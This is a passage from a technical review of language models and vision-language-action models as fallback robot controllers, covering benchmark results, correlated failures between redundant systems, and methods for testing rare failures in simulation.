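| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

All the runs had twice the usual time limit. The extra time alone added only 2.3 to 3.7 points, so the VLAs rarely recovered by continuing to try. The gain for π0.5 is less certain than it appears in the table, because it was 0.7 points instead of 1.6 in the runs that Landeg and Tambe had not used to choose the settings.

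Interrupting a VLA can also spoil a run that would have succeeded, so a recovery method that helps a weak controller can harm a strong one. Suppose a share S of runs would succeed and a share F would fail. If recovery rescues a fraction c of the failures and ruins a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS. On LIBERO's object suite, π0.5 succeeds about 124 times for every failure. In 1,250 runs, recovery could rescue at most about 10 failures, but it would lose about 12 runs if it ruined just 1% of the successes.

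Retracing the arm's path does not put displaced objects back, and the arm may push them further as it returns. Retracing is a reasonable response to a missed grasp, but it would do little about a spill.

### General models as planners

General models do much better on LIBERO-PRO when they decide what to do and leave the movements to other software or to a VLA in a limited role. Zhang and colleagues' system, Harness VLA, uses a coding agent to plan. The agent finds the objects in the images and moves the arm near them with conventional commands. It calls a VLA only for steps involving contact, such as grasping a carton or turning a tap. If a grasp fails, the agent can reposition the arm and call the VLA again.

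This system succeeded in 82.4% of runs across eight settings with Claude Code as the planner and 92.6% with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 50.0% for the same VLA alone.

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) removed the VLA and gave Claude Code some documentation, basic tools and access to ROS 2, the standard software that connects a robot's sensors and controllers. The agent wrote programs to measure the scene and move the arm. It succeeded in 87.0% of runs across the same eight settings.

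Grant and colleagues' system, SPARK, works more like a conventional planner. A 27-billion-parameter language model arranges prepared skills, such as "grasp the bowl", into a sequence. The software looks up the bowl's position only just before carrying out that step.

The next table covers the six settings for which all these systems have results, three with changed positions and three with changed tasks:

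| System | What moves the arm | Preparation | Success | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | VLA | LIBERO demonstrations | 12.8% | Grant and colleagues |
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | LIBERO demonstrations | 18.6% | Grant and colleagues |
| SPARK | prepared skills | skills developed with LIBERO tasks | 74.4% | Grant and colleagues |
| Harness VLA with Claude Code | VLA and conventional commands | VLA training and practice on each task | 87.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
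| OpenRUA with Claude Code | programs the agent writes | no practice | 91.8% | Chu and colleagues |

Harness VLA depends a great deal on practice. Before the test, its planner practiced on one version of each task, with restarts allowed, and saved the steps that succeeded. Without those notes, it succeeded in 79% of runs on one suite when the instruction changed. When the objects swapped places, it succeeded in only 31%, compared with 87% after practice. A fallback controller in an unforeseen emergency would not have had this practice.

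In OpenRUA's test on simulated household tasks, an agent using a general model had similar success rates on the types of task that the benchmark provides for training VLAs (26.3%) and on other types (28.1%). The success rate of a VLA called RLDX-1 fell from 21.3% to 5.0%. The general model therefore coped better with new types of task, though it still failed at most of them.

Chu and colleagues also examined 413 of OpenRUA's failures. They attributed 100 to the agent's own errors, such as letting go of an object before the arm had arrived or sending the hand below the table. In another 140, the agent ran out of time or turns while dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as a freezer door that swung shut. They recommend independent collision checks, motion limits and emergency stops on a real robot, because the agent does not always write its own safeguards correctly.

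### Time to think

OpenRUA's simulator paused simulated time while the agent computed its next step. Grant and colleagues put its limit at 500 turns or 240 minutes per run, which would suit only a robot that can wait safely.

Planning can be faster. SPARK took a median of 17.9 seconds per run in simulation, partly because it can look for an object again without writing a new plan. In one test, the object moved 10 centimetres while the arm was working. SPARK succeeded in 3 of 150 runs with a fixed plan and no recovery, and in 90 of 150 when it could detect the object again and retry.

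This depends on having the right skills in advance. SPARK could stack blocks using only basic movements, but it failed all 20 attempts to wipe a surface until it had a prepared wiping skill. A robot in an unforeseen situation may need a movement that nobody has written a skill for.

Letting the model rewrite its control program removes that limit but takes longer. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 looked at the scene and rewrote the program about ten times during each simulated task. The simulator supplied the objects' positions. The robot succeeded in 35.1% of tasks, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the program only once, and recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps. The median rewrite took 18.8 seconds.

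### Evidence from real robots

The LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and RoboCasa-Shift tests and those behind the recovery figures all ran in simulation, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real robots. A real accident might also change several things at once, for example by knocking the camera and moving the objects. But the switch from real to simulated images does not explain the failures in the LIBERO tests, because those models had learned from demonstrations in the same simulator.

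The real-robot results here come from general models used as planners and are encouraging but limited. SPARK succeeded in 165 of 220 trials on three kinds of robot. When people moved the objects during a task, one robot still succeeded in 38 of 40 trials. The team chose the tasks and tuned the controls for each robot.

Performance also depends heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks.

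A general model may choose a suitable action without being able to predict how its robot's body will respond. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing with a pen. The robot accepts commands for the position of its hand, but the tip of the pen has to touch the paper. The paper's software, KnowBody, keeps a record of relations like the one between hand and pen tip, starting with one recorded movement from a different task. The model can consult this record before acting. In 32 trials on four real tasks, including writing and pouring, the robot completed 75% with KnowBody and 25% without it.

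Damage could make those relations wrong. KnowBody can stop using an entry during a task if new observations contradict it, but a corrected entry must pass validation and is available only in later tasks. If a joint bent during an emergency, KnowBody could stop using the outdated entry but would not have a validated replacement in time.

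## Does the model fail in the same cases as the controller?

A language model could do well in nearly every test and still be a poor fallback. The robot calls its fallback only in cases that have already defeated the nominal controller, and the model may fail in the same cases. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(nominal controller fails) × P(fallback fails | nominal controller has failed)

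where the vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the fallback's failure on demand. It equals the fallback's overall failure rate only if the two fail independently, so that a failure of one gives no information about the other. A safety case that simply multiplies the two overall rates assumes this.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the assumption usually fails for software. In their model, many teams write a program for the same task without any contact. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on it. If an engineer picks two of the programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

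P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

- E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so its square is what independence would predict.
- Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

Two programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

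For example, suppose 99% of a robot's cases are ordinary, and the nominal controller and the fallback each fail in 0.1% of them. In the other 1%, each fails half the time. Within each group of cases, the two fail independently.

- Each controller's overall failure rate: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%
- Joint failures that independence would predict: 0.00599² = 0.000036, or 0.0036%
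- Actual joint failures: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The true figure is about 70 times the prediction. The fallback fails in only 0.6% of cases overall, but it fails in 42% of the cases where the nominal controller has failed (0.0025 / 0.00599), because about 83% of the nominal controller's failures happen in the hard 1% of cases.

A fallback with a worse overall record could be much more useful here. If it failed in 5% of both easy and hard cases, it would fail about eight times as often as the model overall, but only 5% of the time when called, instead of 42%.

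The effect matters even when the hard cases are less hard than this. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but in their model it cuts the rate by a factor of about 100.

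### Designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from the same kind of development process, so they share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. For the flight control software of the A320, for instance, Airbus deliberately had its programs developed in different ways. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the extended formula:

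P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Methods A and B now each have their own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. When the covariance is negative, the methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

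In the example above, the two controllers had all their hard cases in common. The next table keeps every other number the same and changes only the overlap:

| Share of hard cases in common | Both fail | Fallback fails when called |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.25% | 42% |
| Half | 0.13% | 21% |
| One in ten | 0.026% | 4% |
| None | 0.0011% | 0.2% |

Both controllers fail in 0.6% of cases in every row, so an engineer cannot tell from their overall failure rates which row applies. Even an overlap of one in ten gives about seven times as many joint failures as there would be if the controllers failed independently.

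Littlewood and colleagues expect different methods to do better than one method used twice, provided the individual programs are equally reliable. But they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, separately wrote the same program, which read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

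Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if each version had failed independently at its own rate. Eight versions failed at once on two tests.

A version's overall failure rate can be a misleading guide to how well it would back up another version. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Version 20, from California, failed on only 0.09% of all tests, but these included all 323, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 22 was the least reliable, failing on almost 1% of all tests, but it failed on only 36 of the 323.

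Some of the shared faults came from mistakes in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not find that the specification caused these faults.

The programs were short and the programmers were mostly inexperienced, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that backups are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single versions.

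### A planner and a language model

A language model and a geometric planner differ far more than two of the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The planner works from distances and shapes, while the model relies on what it learned from text and images. A model that recognises fire can easily handle the burning roof, which is hard for the planner. Waymo found that distances are hard for a vision-language model, but a planner with laser ranging handles them easily. The model and the planner will therefore probably fail in the same cases less often than the student programs did, but the overlap has to be measured.

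Two of the studies described earlier allow a rough estimate of how often the model fails when the controller does. In Ceder and colleagues' 20 blocked layouts, the nominal controller always failed, the language model failed about 18% of the time, and the hand-written rules failed 10% of the time.

The result for the underwater vehicle is less encouraging. GPT-5.5 made the wrong decision four times as often when the ordinary controller had lost control. It was wrong in 20 of the 60 trials where the tail fin could not correct the pitch, compared with 5 of the 60 where it still could.

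The smaller model, gemma4:12b, aborted every time. It would therefore complement the controller perfectly if the software called it only after a real loss of control, but so would a fixed rule to drop the weight.

### Shared causes

Even controllers with entirely different designs fail together when something they both depend on breaks. Suppose dirt covers a robot's only camera in one case in 1,000, and neither the planner nor the language model can work without the camera. Both then fail in at least 0.1% of cases, almost 30 times the 0.0036% calculated in the earlier example by assuming independent failures. A better language model would not lower that 0.1% minimum.

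Several designs in earlier sections have such a dependency. Semantic Lookout's boat has a single camera, AESOP's language model depends on an object detector, and Ceder and colleagues' model would inherit any error in the robot's own measurements. A wrong map can mislead a planner and a model in the same way, and a flat battery stops both if they run on the same robot.

An engineer can find many of these dependencies by listing what each controller needs, such as sensors, power, computers, maps and radio links, and looking for items on both lists. Littlewood and colleagues describe a nuclear protection system in which two programs have separate sensors, computers and actuators, and either one can shut down the plant. The equivalent for a robot might be to give the fallback its own camera and battery.

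Two programs can make the same mistake even with separate hardware. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors makes joint sensor failures less likely but does not guarantee that the programs' errors in interpreting the data will be independent. For example, two cameras can each send a clear picture of a diver's flag, and both programs can mistake it for a buoy.

### Language models share many of their errors

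Taking the majority answer from several language models makes the fallback more reliable only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

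The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two written responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

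n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three models from three companies provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its individual members because voting raises the error rate on inputs that each model is more likely than not to get wrong. If each model has a 60% chance of being wrong on an input, a majority vote of three models is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time, even when the models err independently on that input. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that adding software versions to a vote can make it less reliable in this way.

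Adding very different models to a panel makes its members' errors more independent, but sometimes lowers its accuracy. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but the small models were wrong so often that the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

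The differences that are easiest to see between two systems may not predict whether they fail in different cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models. Pairs of models shared just as many errors on other tests when their answers to open questions differed more in meaning. But pairs whose text differed more in its sequential patterns, as measured by a compression program, shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs.

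These tests all used text, and none involved a robot, so the exact figures may not apply to robots. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a second company's model would recognise a hazard that the first one missed.

### When models agree

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, but differences in how hard people found the pairs explained little of the shortfall from independence.

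Even that figure may be too optimistic for a fallback, because it averages over easy and hard cases. In the earlier example, each controller is right half the time in the hard 1% of cases. Suppose two models with the same record face a yes-or-no decision in one of those cases, such as whether to land. They are both right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time, so when they agree, they are as likely to be wrong as right. Their agreement is good evidence that they are right in ordinary cases, but it is no evidence of that in the cases that call for a fallback.

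*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a spacecraft study, shows how agreement can hide a wrong answer. The study tested three models on ten written descriptions of faults, each with a list of possible actions. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 80% of the scenarios, Qwen3-A22B in 60% and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%.

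In one scenario, the clocks in a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter had drifted. Correcting them would take eight minutes, and the lost observing time would outweigh the benefit, so the right decision was to tolerate the drift. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks, each with a stated confidence of 0.92. A majority vote among the three models would therefore have been wrong.

The study also reports a "stability" of 98.9% at its less random setting. This measures how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question three times, so it shows only that each model was consistent. Asking one model repeatedly can remove occasional slips, but not mistakes it makes every time. The models' stated confidence barely differed between correct decisions, where it averaged 0.84, and wrong ones, where it averaged 0.82. De Curtò and colleagues nevertheless recommend majority voting,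 but they tested too few scenarios (ten) to show whether it would help.

Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement, because if their answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A warehouse robot could stop and call a person when two models disagree, but a drone low on battery may have to act on one of the answers.

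## How can behaviour in rare situations be tested?

A language model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do once the controller has failed, so engineers have to estimate its failure on demand directly. They can then estimate how dangerous the robot is:

harm per hour ≈ demands per hour × failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the robot calls its fallback. If a demand occurs once every 1,000 hours and the fallback fails on one demand in 100, the robot has an emergency without a working fallback about once every 100,000 hours. This estimate is rough because some failures do no harm and it leaves out emergencies that the detector misses.

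Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for systems that act only when another system gets into trouble, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For a fallback controller, a demand is a situation in which it has to take over. Engineers can often get the rate of demands from a robot's logs. The probability of failure on demand is harder to measure because demands are rare, so most of them have to be created in tests.

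### How many tests are enough

Suppose the fallback passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure on demand is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this approximation the Rule of Three and describes it as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that the risk is zero.

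The last column of the table assumes 250 seconds per answer, about the median for the slower local models in Halba and colleagues' underwater tests.

| Failure on demand to show | Failure-free tests needed | Time for the answers, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 2 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 21 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 87 days |

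One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The engineer would then need about 474 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

Most robot studies are much smaller. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically test a policy (the software that chooses a robot's actions) 20 to 40 times. A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. GPT-5.5 made the right decision in all 30 underwater trials with a large weight shift in cruise, which shows only that it would probably fail less than about 10% of the time in that case.

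Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing becomes impractical for the strictest reliability requirements. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

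A fallback can have an easier target because the robot seldom calls it. Suppose a company wants at most one fallback failure per million hours and expects one demand every 1,000 hours. To show through normal operation that it meets this target, it would need about 3 million hours without a fallback failure. But the target allows one failure per 1,000 demands, and a simulator can produce the necessary 3,000 demands in days. Butler and Finelli also find that testing is feasible for software that receives few inputs and can be tested quickly, though they add that such systems usually don't count as real-time ones.

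This shortcut depends on the simulated demands being realistic. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very large tests feasible. The main doubts now are whether the test software can be trusted and whether it judges the results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that the earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can practically collect.

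### The mix of demands

Three hundred tests of the same emergency show only how the fallback handles that emergency. Its overall failure on demand is a weighted average:

failure on demand = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of real demands that are of kind 1, and p₁ is how often the fallback fails on that kind.

GPT-5.5's decisions after the large weight shift show how much the shares matter. It was never wrong in cruise but was wrong in 67% of trials in descent. If these rates were exact, its failure on demand for this fault would depend entirely on when the fault occurs:

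| Share of demands in descent | Failure on demand |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 60.3% |

A vehicle that cruises under ice for days might belong near the top of the table, and one that dives repeatedly further down. The share of time spent in descent is only a rough guide, because a loose battery could be more likely to slide when the nose is already down.

Running more tests does not help if the mix of situations differs from real use. A model that makes the wrong decision in most descents could still complete 30,000 trials in cruise without an error, and an engineer could then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases to be statistically representative of real use. They add that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability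 estimate from one environment to another.

Engineers can use incident records to estimate what share of demands on the fallback comes from each familiar fault, but nobody knows what share comes from unforeseen situations or how often the model would fail in them. If, say, 5% of demands were of kinds that no test covered, a fallback that handled all the others perfectly could still fail on up to 5% of demands.

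### Creating the emergency on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a robot or its simulator and observing the response. In Halba and colleagues' platform, an operator can choose the size and timing of a fault, combine several faults in one mission, and leave the software to run many combinations overnight. This kind of systematic variation exposed GPT-5.5's weakness in descent, even though a demonstration in cruise would have looked perfect.

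The engineer still decides which faults to inject and can leave out the hardest cases. Halba and colleagues tested weight shifts of 5 and 50 millimetres, but none near the tail fin's limits of 24 millimetres in cruise and 40 in descent, where the right decision changes. GPT-5.5 did worst with the 50-millimetre shift in descent, the case nearest to a limit. Another 100 trials at 35 to 45 millimetres in descent would probably be more informative than another 100 at 5.

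A hazard that depends on meaning requires a scene instead of a fault. Engineers can stage some scenes with props, but testing whether a robot arm will hit a person's hand is dangerous if the hand is real. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, edit images instead:

1. An image model adds a hazard to a real photograph from the robot's overhead camera.
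2. A video model fills in matching views from the robot's other three cameras.
3. The policy chooses its movements from these images.
4. The video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds again.

When told to "close the laptop", the policy shut the lid on a pair of scissors. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. The team then recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

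Edited scenes can reveal real problems without putting anyone at risk, but a person or model first has to think of the hazard. The editing may also make hazards too obvious. In Christensen and colleagues' harbour scenes, GPT-5 beat the simple starboard rule only where an image generator had added the fires and warning signs.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail in simulation. At each step, a learning program chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. Its score has three parts:

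- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to how far the run was from a failure (for two aircraft, their closest distance)
- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance, which lowers the score more for unlikely disturbances

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so failures that are more likely overall score higher. For example, a failure that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a combined probability of 0.001, so it scores higher than one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001.

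Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found a near collision in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first instruction. One then started climbing from below the other.

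The search steers the simulation towards failures, and the encounters were already likely to be close, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when about 6 million were simulated without such a search. The program may also have missed failures in the other 82 searches, so those encounters were not shown to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that software can pass a stress test and still fail an easier one, because it fails on particular combinations of events. Stress tests are more informative for a bridge, which engineers can overload to show that it will hold a normal load.

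A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one of them fails. This would suit a language-model fallback well, because an engineer could search for situations where the model causes a crash but stopping the robot would not, or where a new version of the model fails but the old one does not.

Noisy or unreliable sensors make language-model planners more likely to produce unsafe plans, so Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) apply adaptive stress testing to them in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. They also vary the wording of prompts while keeping the meaning similar. However, adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each disturbance. Engineers can measure how often a sensor drops out, but they have no comparable data for events that have never happened.

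### Testing rare conditions more often

A search finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur. Importance sampling does, by testing rare conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

- F(xᵢ) is 1 if the fallback fails in test i and 0 if it doesn't.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability of the test's conditions in real use.
- q(xᵢ) is their probability in the tests.

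Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in one emergency landing out of 1,000. Its fallback fails in 20% of gusty landings and never in calm ones, so its true probability of failure on demand is 0.02%. In 1,000 ordinary tests, an engineer would expect one gusty landing and probably see no failures.

If the engineer puts gusts into half of the tests instead, about 500 landings are gusty and about 100 of them fail. Each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 555,000 landings to be equally precise.

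But the correction is only as accurate as p. If gusts actually affect one landing in 100, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate, yet the test results would look the same. Conditions that the tests never include add nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to put statistical confidence on the safety of self-driving software, but that the guarantee can be biased because the real distribution of environments is difficult to model. For off-nominal situations, that distribution is the mix of demands, which is unknown.

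### Generated worlds

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build every object and describe how it moves. A newer kind of simulator, often called a world model, learns from video and generates the sensor readings the robot would get after each action.

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions or the layout of the road and other traffic, and they can change the whole scene with a written request. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a drive out of a fire. The software can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

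A simulated driving test is realistic only if other road users react to the car. Waymo likens replaying a recording to stepping into a video, where traffic moves but ignores the car. If the car brakes for a vehicle cutting across three lanes, a useful simulator has to show how the drivers behind the car respond.

Simulation makes it possible to test many scenes that no fleet has recorded, but a realistic scene may still be inaccurate. A convincing image of flood water does not establish how well the brakes will work in it, and there may be no real recording to compare it with. Waymo's announcement gives no figures comparing simulated results with real ones. Its cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the announcement, but Waymo may not have simulated those closures. Waymo says that billions of simulated miles cannot replace driving without a human in the car.

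### Do simulated results match real ones?

Several studies of robot arms have compared policies' scores in generated worlds with their scores on real robots, and the results look excellent at first. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a generated world where they could react to each new image, and GPT-4o judged whether they had succeeded. The correlation with their scores on real robots was 0.989, and the test took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each, with GPT-5 as the judge.

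These correlations show that a simulator can identify the better policies, but not that it predicts their failure rates accurately. If three policies succeed 90%, 94% and 98% of the time on a real robot and the simulator predicts 45%, 47% and 49%, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is half the real figure.

Simulators can underestimate or overestimate how well a policy will perform. Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials to check their video simulator. It ranked eight versions of a policy accurately and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than new backgrounds or clutter, but its predicted success rates were too low. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its simulator underrated policies on familiar actions and overrated them on unfamiliar ones. Overrating is more worrying for a fallback, since an engineer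 could approve a controller that fails in practice.

Some simulated events are also physically impossible. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Their episodes lasted eight seconds, which would be too short to test most of the recoveries described in earlier sections. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A fallback is likely to reach new states because the robot calls it when something has gone wrong.

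Badithela and colleagues correct for such errors by running some of the same tests on a real robot. Their estimate of the real success rate is

simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result)

where the second average covers only the tests run both ways. Suppose a fallback fails in 4% of 1,000 simulated tests. The engineer repeats 100 of them on a real robot and counts seven failures, whereas the same 100 had only three in simulation. The correction adds four points, for an estimated failure rate of 8%.

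The better the simulator predicts individual results, the more real tests it saves. Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects. Across these objects, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real tests and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from about 19 points to 16 on a 100-point scale. Getting the same precision from real tests alone would have taken over 25% more of them, but a 16-point interval is still far too wide to show a failure rate below 1%.

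A second policy, π0, had to put objects into a box from several starting positions. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59. Without the hardest one, it fell to about −0.05. The simulator could predict that one position was difficult, but not which of the remaining attempts would fail. This seriously limits its use for testing a good fallback, because once engineers have fixed the obvious problems, the remaining failures may be the ones a simulator predicts worst.

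### Repeated answers, prompts and new versions

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one successful run proves little. Halba and colleagues therefore repeated every condition ten times.

But repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. Suppose an engineer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for panels of judges gives 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give. New scenarios usually add more information than further repeats.

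The prompt is part of the system under test. Each of Halba and colleagues' 30-trial figures combines three versions of the prompt, but a real vehicle would probably use only one. Ten trials of that prompt without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even a small change to the prompt can matter. On Christensen and colleagues' boat, telling GPT-5 to prefer moving reduced its share of acceptable choices by nine percentage points.

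Replacing the model may invalidate the old test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A new version of a language model may change its answers to every question, so a cautious engineer would restart the count of failure-free tests from zero.

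A company can avoid unexpected changes to the model by storing a fixed copy on the robot. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the company depends on the provider to keep the old version available. The company also has to retest when other parts change, such as the object detector that writes the scene description. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the complete robot will fail safely in unforeseen conditions.

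### Who marks the test?

Thousands of simulated runs are too many for people to watch, so researchers often have another model judge them. When failures are rare, even small errors by the judge can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a fallback fails once in 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but mislabels 1% of the successes as failures. In 10,000 runs, it would report nine real failures and about 100 false ones, so the measured failure rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

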